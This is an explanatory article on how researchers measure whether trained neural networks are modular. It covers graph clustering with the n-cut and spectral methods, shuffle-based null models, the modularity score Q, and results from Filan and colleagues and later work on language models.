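# Measuring whether trained neural networks become modular

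## What it means to call a trained network modular

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, which a computer tunes by working through examples. Such networks can recognise images, translate text and write program code, but engineers do not design their inner workings by hand. A trained network is modular if those workings divide into parts, as a car divides into engine, brakes and steering. Each part, or module, can be treated as a unit because it is densely connected inside, because it does one job, or both. Ordinary training does not require a network to have modules, so researchers have to measure whether it does.

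### Neurons, weights and training

The basic element is the neuron, or unit, a function that takes in several numbers and returns one. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write it as σ(w·x + b). The neuron multiplies each input in x by the corresponding weight in w, adds up the products and a number b (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function σ. One common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output for a given x is called its activation.

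Suppose a ReLU neuron has two inputs, u and v, with weights of −1 and 1 and no bias. When u = 3 and v = 5, its activation is 2. When u = 7 and v = 4, the weighted sum is −3, so the activation is 0. If a second neuron passes u on unchanged, the sum of the two activations is always the larger of u and v. The sum is 3 + 2 = 5 in the first case and 7 + 0 = 7 in the second.

Neurons are arranged in an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer. In a feedforward network, each layer after the first takes its inputs from the layer before it. A recurrent network also feeds its hidden activations back in at the next time step. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. In *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) explain that a network picks up patterns in data, and people recognise some of them as features afterwards. They warn that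 hidden neurons are caricatured when introductions picture them, as they often do, as detectors for fur or paws.

To set the parameters, training runs the network on examples with known answers and computes a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient of the loss shows how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Unless a designer adds a term for internal structure, the loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss even if they differ inside.

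### Near-decomposability

In this literature, the idea that division into parts makes a complex thing intelligible goes back to Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak, though not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

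We can also write the rates of heat flow between cubicles as a matrix, listing cubicles of the same room next to one another. The large entries then form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is either zero or smaller than some small number ε. Simon concluded that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperature. Someone studying such a system can therefore ignore most of the detail of how the parts interact. Simon thought that complex systems without this structure might largely "escape our observation and our understanding".

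Interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, rests on the same reasoning. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe reverse engineering as breaking a system into simpler parts that can be studied in relative isolation. They assume some modularity, since without it there would be no separable parts to find. They add that the obvious candidates, such as single neurons or whole layers, often fail to match any one interpretable computation. Modularity appeals to Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, because an analyst could inspect modules one at a time and combine the results into an account of the whole network. AI alignment researchers share this hope. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) treats the question of when a network has a semantically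 meaningful decomposition as still open.

Simon's argument gives only limited reason to expect trained networks to be modular. He noted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems, and argued that they are common in nature because of how complex things form. In his example, a watchmaker who builds from small stable subassemblies loses little work at each interruption and finishes a watch about four thousand times faster than one who must start again from loose parts. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters together and has no obvious counterpart to a finished subassembly. Simon's two propositions also don't transfer directly, because they concern flows that even out over time, whereas a network has thresholds, and a few weak links into a threshold can decide an answer. His matrix does carry over, with neurons in place of cubicles and weights in place of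 heat flow, and one can look for blocks in it.

### Three claims under one word

*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) calls the definition of modularity an open problem. Modularity is hard to define partly because the word covers three separate claims.

A network is structurally modular if it divides into groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) uses this structural sense, defining modularity as the property that makes a network decomposable into subnetworks based on its connectivity. Modularity can also be defined by function, in terms of specialization and reuse. Specialization means that different parts do different jobs, and reuse means that the same part does the same job wherever that job arises. This pairing comes from *Are Neural Nets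 Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020).

A small imagined network shows how much the three can differ. It has a left and a right set of inputs, two hidden layers and one output. Each question goes to one side, and the other side receives zeros. A question consists of two positive numbers and a switch that sets whether the correct output is their sum or the larger of them. The hidden layers contain four groups of neurons, labelled A, B, C and D. All four designs below give the right answer to every question.

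| Design | Links among hidden neurons | Sum, left | Larger, left | Sum, right | Larger, right | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by side | Strong within A+B and within C+D, none across | A+B | A+B | C+D | C+D | Structural modularity only |
| Four circuits | Equally strong everywhere | A | B | C | D | Specialization only |
| One pool | Everywhere, without groups | All | All | All | All | Reuse only |
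| Shared tools | Strong within A+B and within C+D, none across | A+B | C+D | A+B | C+D | All three |

In the split-by-side design, the wiring divides cleanly into two halves, but every neuron takes part in both operations, and the network implements addition twice. The four-circuits design keeps the operations entirely separate. Each first-layer neuron has a weight of 1 to the second-layer neurons in its own circuit and a weight of −1 to those in the other circuits. ReLU sets the resulting negative totals to zero, so only one circuit is active at a time. However, the wiring has no groups, because the connections between circuits are as strong as those within them.

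The one-pool design uses every part of the network for everything, which is reuse only in a weak sense. Csordás and colleagues would not call it modular, because they require specialization. A programmer would write the shared-tools design, but the loss does not favor it, because all four designs produce identical outputs.

The table treats "sum" and "larger" as the jobs, and its results depend on that choice. If the jobs were "left question" and "right question" instead, the split-by-side design would be perfectly specialized and the shared-tools design would not be specialized at all. Any claim about function requires someone to choose a list of functions first.

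Experiments have found networks that satisfy one claim of modularity but fail another. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built recurrent networks from two dense modules of 25 neurons each, joined by an adjustable number of links. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit and in principle needed to tell the other only whether its digit was odd or even, which takes one bit. Even with only about a ninth of the possible links between them, which counts as high structural modularity by the usual score, the modules specialized only weakly in their own digits. A ninth is still about 70 links in each direction, enough to carry much more than one bit.

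Csordás and colleagues found specialization without reuse. They trained networks to add two pairs of numbers that entered and left through separate neurons, and looked for the weights that each addition needed. The two sets of weights hardly overlapped. When they deleted the weights for one pair, accuracy on the other stayed between 92 and 100 percent. Training had in effect produced two adders, although one could have handled both pairs. Reuse matters because a part that serves every occurrence of an operation is also trained on every occurrence. For example, a multiplier that handles both a × b and (c + d) × e is trained on a wider range of numbers than one that handles only a × b, so it should cope better with unfamiliar numbers.

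### The common measuring recipe

Most attempts to measure modularity draw on the same six steps. The researcher chooses the units, decides what counts as a link between them, partitions them into groups, scores the partition, compares the score with chance, and tests whether the groups matter to the network's behaviour. Few studies take all six steps, and the choice made at each one can change whether the network is judged modular.

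Neurons are the usual units. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the unit is normally a channel, meaning all the activations that one filter produces. Csordás and colleagues object that two computations can run through the same neuron on different weights, so their method picks out individual weights. Others replace single neurons with directions in the space of activations, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, show how much the choice of unit can matter. They trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and compared two that share no computation, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They tested for double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs the first task and spares the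 second, while damage to another part does the reverse.

In networks with the S-shaped activation function tanh, sets of neurons scored 0.00 on an index of double dissociation. The index rose to 0.37 after a rotation of the activation space and to 0.47 after a more flexible linear transformation. In networks with softplus, a smoothed ReLU, sets of neurons scored 0.59 without any transformation. This is strong evidence that a network can appear non-modular because of the units chosen for analysis. However, the search for the transformation used the correct answers to both tasks, so the result does not show that the division can be found without them.

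Filan and colleagues measure the link between two neurons by the absolute size of the weight between them, which requires no data. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) try both this measure and the squared correlation between two neurons' activations over many inputs. Both measures discard the sign, which was the only thing that separated the circuits in the four-circuits design above. Lange and colleagues distinguish upstream similarity, where two units respond similarly to inputs, from downstream similarity, where changing either unit affects the outputs similarly. Units that are similar in one respect need not be similar in the other.

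The units and links form a graph, which an algorithm divides into groups. Studies set the number of groups differently. Filan and colleagues use twelve, while Hod and colleagues use sixteen or, for large image classifiers, thirty-two. Lange and colleagues don't fix the number in advance but search for the division with the highest score. Other studies don't search for a division. Béna and Goodman build two modules into the network beforehand, and Csordás and colleagues start with a task and identify the weights it needs.

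The two most common scores are the normalized cut, or n-cut, and the modularity score Q. The n-cut takes the share of each group's connection weight that leaves the group and sums these shares over all groups. Q is the share of connection weight inside groups minus the share expected if links fell at random while every unit kept its total connection weight. A higher Q or a lower n-cut means a more modular network. Q is awkward to interpret because its maximum depends on the number of groups. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, note that with g groups of equal size Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/g, so 0.45 is close to the maximum of 0.5 for two groups but far from the maximum of 0.9 for ten.

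A modularity score needs a baseline, since even a random network divides better in some ways than in others. The usual baseline is a null model, a randomized network that shows what score chance alone would give. Researchers must choose which properties of the original network the randomization preserves. Filan and colleagues shuffle the weights within each layer, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement.

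Researchers can do all of this without finding out what any group does. To connect groups with behaviour, they remove or overwrite one (an ablation, or lesion) and measure which abilities get worse. Hod and colleagues derive their tests from an idealized modular network that meets three conditions: the overall task needs every sub-task, a single group carries out each sub-task, and no group carries out more than one. The first two conditions imply that removing a group should hurt performance, and the third implies that the neurons in a group should respond to related features of the input. Since removing almost any neurons does some damage, Hod and colleagues compare each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group can pass this comparison without being specialized. In the split-by-side design, removing A+B would eliminate every answer on the left, and a researcher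 who recorded only total accuracy would conclude that the module is important without learning that it both adds and compares.

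## Clustering the graph of weights

Filan and colleagues turn a network's weights into a graph, divide the graph into clusters with a standard algorithm, and score the division with the n-cut. In 2021 they applied this procedure to image classifiers, from small networks that recognise handwritten digits to large ones that recognise objects in photographs.

### From a network to a graph

The simplest case is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feedforward network in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Each neuron becomes a node in the graph, including the input pixels and the output neurons. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. The graph is undirected and omits biases and any neurons with no remaining connections.

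In a convolutional network, the nodes are the channels of the hidden convolutional layers. One channel acts on another through a two-dimensional slice of a filter, and the edge weight is the L1 norm of this slice, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Filan and colleagues got much the same results with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Many convolutional networks also apply batch normalization between layers, which divides each channel's values by their running standard deviation and multiplies them by a learned factor γ. Since this scaling changes how strongly one channel affects the next, the edge weights include it too.

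Two networks that compute the same function can have different graphs. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged but changes the edge weights, and usually the n-cut.

### The n-cut, worked by hand

Let Aᵢⱼ be the weight of the edge between neurons i and j, or zero if there is no edge. The degree of neuron i is the total weight of its edges, dᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ. The volume of a set of neurons X, written vol(X), is the sum of their degrees. If W(X, X̄) is the total weight of the edges between X and the rest of the network, then a division into k clusters has the score

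n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ).

Consider a network with inputs 1 and 2, hidden neurons 3 and 4, and outputs 5 and 6. The edges 1–3, 3–5, 2–4 and 4–6 have weight 4, and the edges 1–4, 2–3, 3–6 and 4–5 have weight 1. Each input and output therefore has degree 5, and each hidden neuron has degree 10. Here are three ways to divide the network in two:

| Division | Weight crossing | Volume of each cluster | n-cut |
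|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6} | 4 | 20 | 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 10 | 20 | 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.0 |
| {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 6} | 16 | 20 | 16/20 + 16/20 = 1.6 |

With six neurons, one can check every division, but finding the lowest n-cut in a large graph is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Filan and colleagues therefore use an approximation called spectral clustering.

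Spectral clustering starts from the normalized Laplacian, the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list of numbers, one per neuron, by this matrix replaces each number with its difference from the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector is a list that this multiplication only scales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. The algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and uses each neuron's k numbers as its coordinates. It then groups the resulting points with k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the average of its points.

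In the example, the first eigenvector assigns 1 to every neuron and has eigenvalue 0. The second assigns 1 to neurons 1, 3 and 5 and −1 to neurons 2, 4 and 6. For neuron 1, the weighted average over its neighbours is (4 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/5 = 0.6, which differs from its own value by 0.4. The same calculation works for the other five neurons, so the eigenvalue is 0.4. Each neuron's values in the two eigenvectors place it at either (1, 1) or (1, −1), and k-means returns the first division in the table. No other division into two clusters has a lower n-cut, because the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues is a lower bound on the n-cut and this division reaches it. In real networks the points are scattered, and the algorithm may miss the best division.

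### Absolute and relative clusterability

The n-cut divided by k, the number of clusters, is a probability. If we pick a cluster at random and then pick one of the edges attached to its neurons, with heavier edges more likely, it is the probability that the edge leads out of the cluster. If we assign neurons at random to k clusters of equal volume, the other end of an edge lies in the same cluster about one time in k. The probability of leaving is then about 1 − 1/k, so the n-cut is about k − 1.

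Before training, the MLPs and small convolutional networks that Filan and colleagues use show almost no clustering. With twelve clusters, a random division scores about 11, the untrained MLPs score between 10.2 and 10.4, and the untrained convolutional networks score between 10.90 and 10.95. About 86 percent of the edge weight of a typical cluster in the MLPs leaves the cluster, compared with 91 percent in the convolutional networks and 92 percent for a random division.

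The n-cut measures what Filan and colleagues call absolute clusterability. To measure relative clusterability, they shuffle the weights within each layer 50 times, cluster each shuffled network and count how many have an n-cut as low as the original's. A network can be relatively clusterable, with a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, even if most of the weight on each cluster's edges goes to other clusters. A network can also have a low n-cut only because a few large weights dominate its layers, in which case its shuffles have n-cuts that are as low or lower.

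Layers complicate both measures because edges join only adjacent layers. A cluster confined to a few neighbouring layers therefore keeps more of its edge weight internal than a random set of neurons would. This probably explains why VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, scores only 8.45 to 8.63 before training.

The problem is most visible with two clusters, where Filan and colleagues found n-cuts of 0.31 to 0.33 in pruned MLPs, but none of the 40 networks scored lower than all its shuffles. If weights had the same average size in every layer, cutting these MLPs between the first and second hidden layers would score about 0.34. Shuffling weights within layers does not change the score of such a cut, so comparing networks with their shuffles could hardly have detected anything. Results with 4, 7 or 10 clusters resembled those with 12. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*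 (2025) describes a related problem with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for divisions with a high modularity score Q. In MLPs, the groups it returned spanned too few layers to trace information from input to output.

### Multilayer perceptrons

In the main experiment, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They compared ordinary training with three forms of regularization. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, in this case half of them. L1 regularization adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 adds one proportional to the sum of their squares. After 20 passes through the data, they trained for another 20 while pruning (deleting the smallest weights) until 90 percent of the weights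 were gone. They included pruning because pressure to limit the number of connections may be what makes biological networks modular.

They trained five networks in each condition. The table gives the average n-cut for each condition, with the average for shuffled networks in brackets. It also gives the number of networks that had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles.

| Regularization | Pruned | MNIST | Lower than all shuffles | Fashion-MNIST | Lower than all shuffles |
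|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 10.02 (10.17) | 5 of 5 | 9.88 (10.08) | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 (10.30) | 5 of 5 | 9.70 (10.05) | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | No | 9.06 (6.50) | 0 of 5 | 8.41 (7.21) | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | No | 9.64 (9.39) | 1 of 5 | 9.47 (9.19) | 0 of 5 |
| None | Yes | 8.88 (9.18) | 5 of 5 | 8.69 (9.03) | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.35 (9.25) | 5 of 5 | 8.11 (9.13) | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | Yes | 10.06 (2.72) | 0 of 5 | 9.94 (4.59) | 0 of 5 |
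| L2 | Yes | 8.34 (8.60) | 3 of 5 | 8.52 (8.75) | 3 of 5 |

Ordinary training barely lowers the n-cut, although the small difference from the shuffled networks is reliable. Pruning lowers it by more than 1, but most of that drop comes from having fewer connections, since the n-cut of the shuffled networks falls by almost as much. Pruning combined with dropout lowers the n-cut the most relative to the shuffled networks. Even then, about 68 percent of a typical cluster's weight in the Fashion-MNIST networks leads outside the cluster.

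The results for L1 regularization show why absolute and relative clusterability need separate treatment. Among the unpruned networks, those trained with L1 have the lowest n-cuts, but shuffling their weights lowers the n-cuts much further. This is probably because L1 leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones. Shuffling scatters the large weights into small isolated groups, whereas in the trained network they have to connect into paths from input to output.

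L2 has a less consistent effect. Filan and colleagues write that it does not promote absolute clusterability after pruning, but their average n-cuts are lower with L2 than without regularization on both datasets. Some L2 networks had n-cuts near zero because a few small groups of neurons had become practically disconnected from the rest. The researchers retrained these networks until the n-cut rose, because they judged that the near-zero score did not describe the bulk of the network. The L2 averages therefore exclude these near-zero results.

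Training does not lower the n-cut unless the network learns something. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks failed to learn. Before pruning, the n-cuts stayed at about 10.3, as in untrained networks, and after pruning they matched those of the shuffles. Extending training to a thousand passes through the data made no difference. With 3,000 random images, networks without dropout memorized every label. After pruning, all ten had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, with an average of 8.75 compared with 9.15 for the shuffles. Random labels contain no sub-tasks, so a network can become relatively clusterable without dividing a task into meaningful parts.

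### Convolutional networks

The results for MLPs did not carry over to small convolutional networks with three convolutional layers. Of the 40 pruned networks that Filan and colleagues trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, none scored lower than all its shuffles. L2 regularization without pruning gave the clearest positive result, though it had done little for the MLPs. All ten networks trained this way scored lower than their shuffles, with average n-cuts of 8.05 on MNIST and 9.30 on Fashion-MNIST, against 10.25 and 10.58 for the shuffles. Pruning these networks raised their averages to 10.75 and 10.45, well above the averages for the pruned networks' shuffles.

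Filan and colleagues also trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Without pruning, only one of 25 networks scored lower than all its shuffles. With pruning, all five networks trained with dropout scored lower than all their shuffles, as did four of the five trained with both dropout and L2. Their average n-cuts were 6.34 and 6.14, against about 8 for the shuffles. Networks trained with L1 and pruning averaged 4.70, but their shuffles averaged 0.74. The combination of pruning and dropout thus worked in this larger network, as it had in the MLPs, but neither was sufficient alone.

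The largest networks in the study were six models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Filan and colleagues compared each with 100 shuffles. VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 each scored lower than all of their shuffles, and Inception-V3 scored lower than all but one. ResNet-18 scored about 7 percent below the average of its shuffles, but ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 scored only about 1 percent below.

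Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six models, 2.91. Filan and colleagues attribute this to the separate branches in its architecture. Shuffling the weights preserves those branches and gives an average n-cut of 2.94, so the arrangement of the learned weights contributes almost nothing to the low score. The comparison used only one trained copy of each model, so it does not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

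### Tasks built for parallel processing

If clusters form because different parts of a network compute different things, tasks with separable parts should produce more of them. Filan and colleagues tested this with "halves" datasets, in which each input is two narrowed images side by side. In the "same" version, both images belong to the same class, which is the answer. In the "diff" version, the images' classes are independent, and the answer is their sum modulo 10, so a 7 beside a 5 gives 2. A network could process the two images separately and combine the results at the end.

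The prediction held for relative clusterability. All 20 MLPs trained on "diff" data had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles, compared with 13 of the 20 trained on "same" data. It did not hold consistently for absolute clusterability. Among pruned networks, "diff" data gave a lower average n-cut than "same" data on MNIST (8.46 against 8.92) but a higher one on Fashion-MNIST (8.64 against 8.45). The n-cut also doesn't show whether any cluster corresponds to the left or right image, which is the main point of the hypothesis.

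Convolutional networks process every position in an image in the same way, so Filan and colleagues placed the two images in separate input channels instead. In these "stack" datasets, "diff" data gave slightly lower n-cuts than "same" data in all four comparisons. But only four of the 20 "diff" networks, all unpruned, and none of the 20 "same" networks scored lower than all their shuffles. Separable tasks seem to make convolutional networks only slightly more modular.

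In a third task, MLPs received two numbers, x and y, and had to compute 512 polynomials built from the same nine terms, such as x²y. Filan and colleagues expected the networks to compute the terms somewhat independently and combine them in the output layer. Without regularization, all five networks scored lower than all their shuffles both before and after pruning. After pruning, the networks averaged 8.01 and the shuffles 9.30. With L1 regularization and pruning, the averages fell to 6.67 and 8.47, and all five networks again scored lower than their shuffles. Relative to the shuffles, L1 had the opposite effect on the image tasks, so it does not consistently help or harm clusterability.

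Mixing two unrelated tasks did not consistently lower the n-cut. Filan and colleagues combined MNIST with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. The resulting n-cuts fell between those for the two datasets alone, although they had expected the network to form separate regions for the two kinds of image and so have a lower n-cut than either dataset gave alone. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, mixtures of MNIST and CIFAR-10 generally gave lower n-cuts than either dataset alone.

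### "Surprisingly modular" and "rather monolithic"

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) used four clusters and compared each network with 320 shuffles. Most pruned MLPs trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. The title refers to this relative result, but is easy to misread as a claim that the networks divide cleanly. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". With four clusters, a random division has an n-cut of about 3. Untrained MLPs scored 2.3 to 2.45, and trained and pruned ones averaged between 1.73 and 2.06, depending on the dataset and on dropout. In the trained and pruned networks, between 43 and 52 percent of a typical cluster's weight still connected it to other clusters.

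In their 2021 summary, Filan and colleagues conclude that MLPs trained on image classification are reliably more clusterable than their shuffles unless L1 or L2 regularization is used, but they leave out a counterexample from the 2020 experiments. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, ten MLPs trained without dropout on greyscale CIFAR-10 images were all less clusterable than every one of their shuffles before pruning. After pruning, five still were, and only one was more clusterable than all its shuffles. These networks classified only about 42 percent of test images correctly, so they may be poor examples of successful training. However, dropout left accuracy about the same, and nine of the ten pruned networks trained with it were more clusterable than all their shuffles, so poor accuracy alone does not explain the results without dropout.

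### Later work on language models

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, adapted the spectral method to one layer at a time. They measured the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters, rather than the n-cut. This share is about 1/k for a random division into k clusters. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.6 with two clusters, against 0.5 by chance, and they describe such clusters as "highly enmeshed". Pythia-70m, a small language model, also scored 0.60 with two clusters. It scored 0.24 with four clusters and 0.12 with eight, slightly below the chance levels of 0.25 and 0.125.

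These scores are weaker evidence against clusters than they appear. The algorithm printed in Golechha and colleagues' paper runs k-means separately on a layer's input and output neurons and never matches the two sets of groups, so even a highly clusterable layer could score close to chance.

Other researchers have replaced neurons with larger units. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) maps the attention heads of the language model GPT-2. These 144 components move information between positions in a text. Two heads share an edge if the analysis selects at least one of three possible channels between them. The Louvain algorithm divided the 133 heads in the main connected part of the graph into five communities, with a modularity score Q of 0.283. This is well below the maximum of 0.8 for five equal groups, and the algorithm would find some positive Q even in a random graph. The division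 was fairly stable, though. Across ten runs from random starting points, Q stayed between 0.264 and 0.285, and all five induction heads, which help the model continue repeated sequences, always fell in the same community.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion parameters and is the largest model in this group of studies. It reports thousands of small groups of neurons associated with behaviours such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3 percent of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed tests for both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. These tests concern what the neurons do, so the result supports functional modularity for some behaviours but does not show whether the model's weights form clusters.

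## Telling real clusters from chance

A clustering algorithm returns clusters whether or not a network has any. When weights are uneven, some groups of neurons are more strongly connected than others by chance, and the algorithm searches for those groups. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, calculated how large this effect is in random graphs, where every pair of nodes has the same probability of a link. With 200 nodes and a probability of 2 percent, a random division into seven equal groups leaves about 8 links inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that one with about 36 links inside each group typically exists, which puts 63 percent of all links inside groups even though the graph was generated without any group structure. A clustering score therefore means little until we compare it with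 the scores the same algorithm finds in networks without structure.

### The shuffle test

Filan and colleagues compare each network with N shuffled copies. If r of these have an n-cut at least as low as the original's, the usual estimate of the p-value is (r + 1)/(N + 1), where the added ones count the original as one more arrangement. If training arranged the weights no differently from a shuffle, each of the N + 1 networks would be equally likely to have the lowest n-cut, so the original would have it with probability 1/(N + 1). This is also the smallest p-value the test can give.

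| Shuffles | Smallest possible p-value | Where researchers used this number |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/51 ≈ 0.020 | Most of the 2021 experiments |
| 100 | 1/101 ≈ 0.010 | The ImageNet models |
| 320 | 1/321 ≈ 0.003 | The 2020 experiments and the 2021 tests with 2, 4, 7 or 10 clusters |

A p-value of 1/51 is weak evidence when a study tests many networks. One of the 25 unpruned VGG-16 networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, but 25 networks without any structure would produce at least one such result 39 percent of the time. The evidence is much stronger when all five networks in a condition have lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, as the MLPs without regularization did. The probability of this happening by chance is (1/51)⁵, or about one in 345 million.

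A network that scores lower than all its shuffles gets the minimum p-value, however large the margin. Filan and colleagues therefore also report a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the network's n-cut and the average of its shuffles. On MNIST, unpruned MLPs without regularization scored about 4 standard deviations below their shuffles, and pruned MLPs with dropout scored about 23 below, although both groups had the minimum p-value.

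The Z-score depends on how much the shuffles vary, so it doesn't measure how clusterable a network is. ResNet-18 differed from the average of its shuffles by 7 percent, which was only about 2 standard deviations. ResNet-50 differed by 1 percent, but that was roughly 60 standard deviations because its shuffles were so alike. The percentage difference is the better guide to the size of the effect.

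### What the shuffles leave open

Shuffling within layers keeps the size of each layer and every weight value, including the zeros. So if a network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions, a few large weights or many missing connections don't alone explain the difference. But shuffling changes the total strength of each neuron's connections, so differences in strength between neurons could still explain it. In convolutional networks, Filan and colleagues shuffle the edge weights after building the graph, which amounts to moving whole filter slices between pairs of channels.

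The six-neuron network from the previous section shows how this can happen. Each of its two layers of connections contains two weights of 4 and two of 1, and its best division, into two parallel paths, has an n-cut of 0.4. There are six ways to arrange the weights in each layer, so there are 36 possible networks. Six of them have a best n-cut of 0.4 and none has a lower one, so even this cleanly divided network would have a p-value of about 1/6.

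In four of those six networks, the strong weights form two parallel paths. In the other two, one hidden neuron has strong connections from both inputs and weak connections to both outputs, while the second hidden neuron has the reverse. The best division puts the inputs with the first hidden neuron and the outputs with the second. These clusters reflect how much weight each neuron receives and sends, not a separation of the computation into parallel streams. A null model that fixed every neuron's total incoming and outgoing weight would reproduce such a network exactly, so its low n-cut would no longer count as evidence of clustering.

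Pruning could also explain the low n-cuts, since it determines which connections exist. To test this, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the non-zero weights in some representative pruned MLPs, which preserves the number of connections each neuron has but not their total weight. The trained networks still had lower n-cuts than these shuffles, so the placement of the surviving weights matters. But these shuffles had lower n-cuts than the ordinary ones, especially for networks trained with dropout, so part of the difference between a pruned network and its ordinary shuffles comes from the pattern of connections that pruning leaves.

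### Small detached groups

The n-cut counts every cluster equally, however small. Suppose 11 pairs of neurons in a network lose almost all their connections to the rest. With 12 clusters, the algorithm can make each pair a cluster and put everything else in the twelfth. Each pair adds almost nothing to the n-cut, because almost none of its weight leaves the pair. The twelfth cluster also adds almost nothing, because its links to the pairs are tiny compared with its volume. The n-cut is close to zero, even if the twelfth cluster contains nearly all the neurons and has no modular structure.

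This failure led Filan and colleagues to retrain some of their L2-regularized MLPs, and it can also affect the shuffles. Pruned VGG-16 networks trained with L2 had an average n-cut of 8.70, while their shuffles averaged 1.73, probably because shuffling created small detached groups. Such groups can therefore make a network pass the shuffle test when they occur in the network, or fail it when they occur in the shuffles, and neither result is informative. Reporting cluster sizes would reveal both problems.

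### The modularity score Q

A tiny detached group has little effect on Q, because Q weights each group by its share of the links. Newman and Girvan introduced the score in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (2004). Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as

Q = Σₛ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²],

where L is the number of links in the graph, lₛ is the number inside group s, and dₛ is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes. The second term comes from a null model that cuts every link in half and joins the halves at random, so that every node keeps its degree. One end of a link then lies in group s with probability dₛ/2L, and both ends do with probability (dₛ/2L)². In a weighted graph, total weights replace the numbers of links. The six-neuron network has a total weight of 20, and each of its two paths has 8 of this inside it and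 a total degree of 20. Its Q is 2 × (8/20 − (20/40)²) = 0.3.

This null model keeps the degrees but ignores the layers, so it allows links between neurons in the same layer, which a feedforward network cannot have. A network with four layers of equal size and identical weights everywhere has no structure apart from its layers. Yet splitting it between the second and third layers leaves two thirds of the weight inside the halves, compared with one half under the null model, so Q is about 0.17. Keeping the degrees doesn't solve the problem with neuron strength either. The six-neuron network that divides into an input side and an output side also has a Q of 0.3, because every neuron has the same total degree as in the network with parallel paths.

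The null model also gives the expected score for one fixed division, but researchers report the highest score they can find among all divisions. The best division of the 200-node random graph described above has a Q of about 0.49, even though Fortunato and Barthélemy write that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real modules. They also note that Q is meaningful only in comparison with random graphs of the same size, and Guimerà and colleagues recommend always making that comparison.

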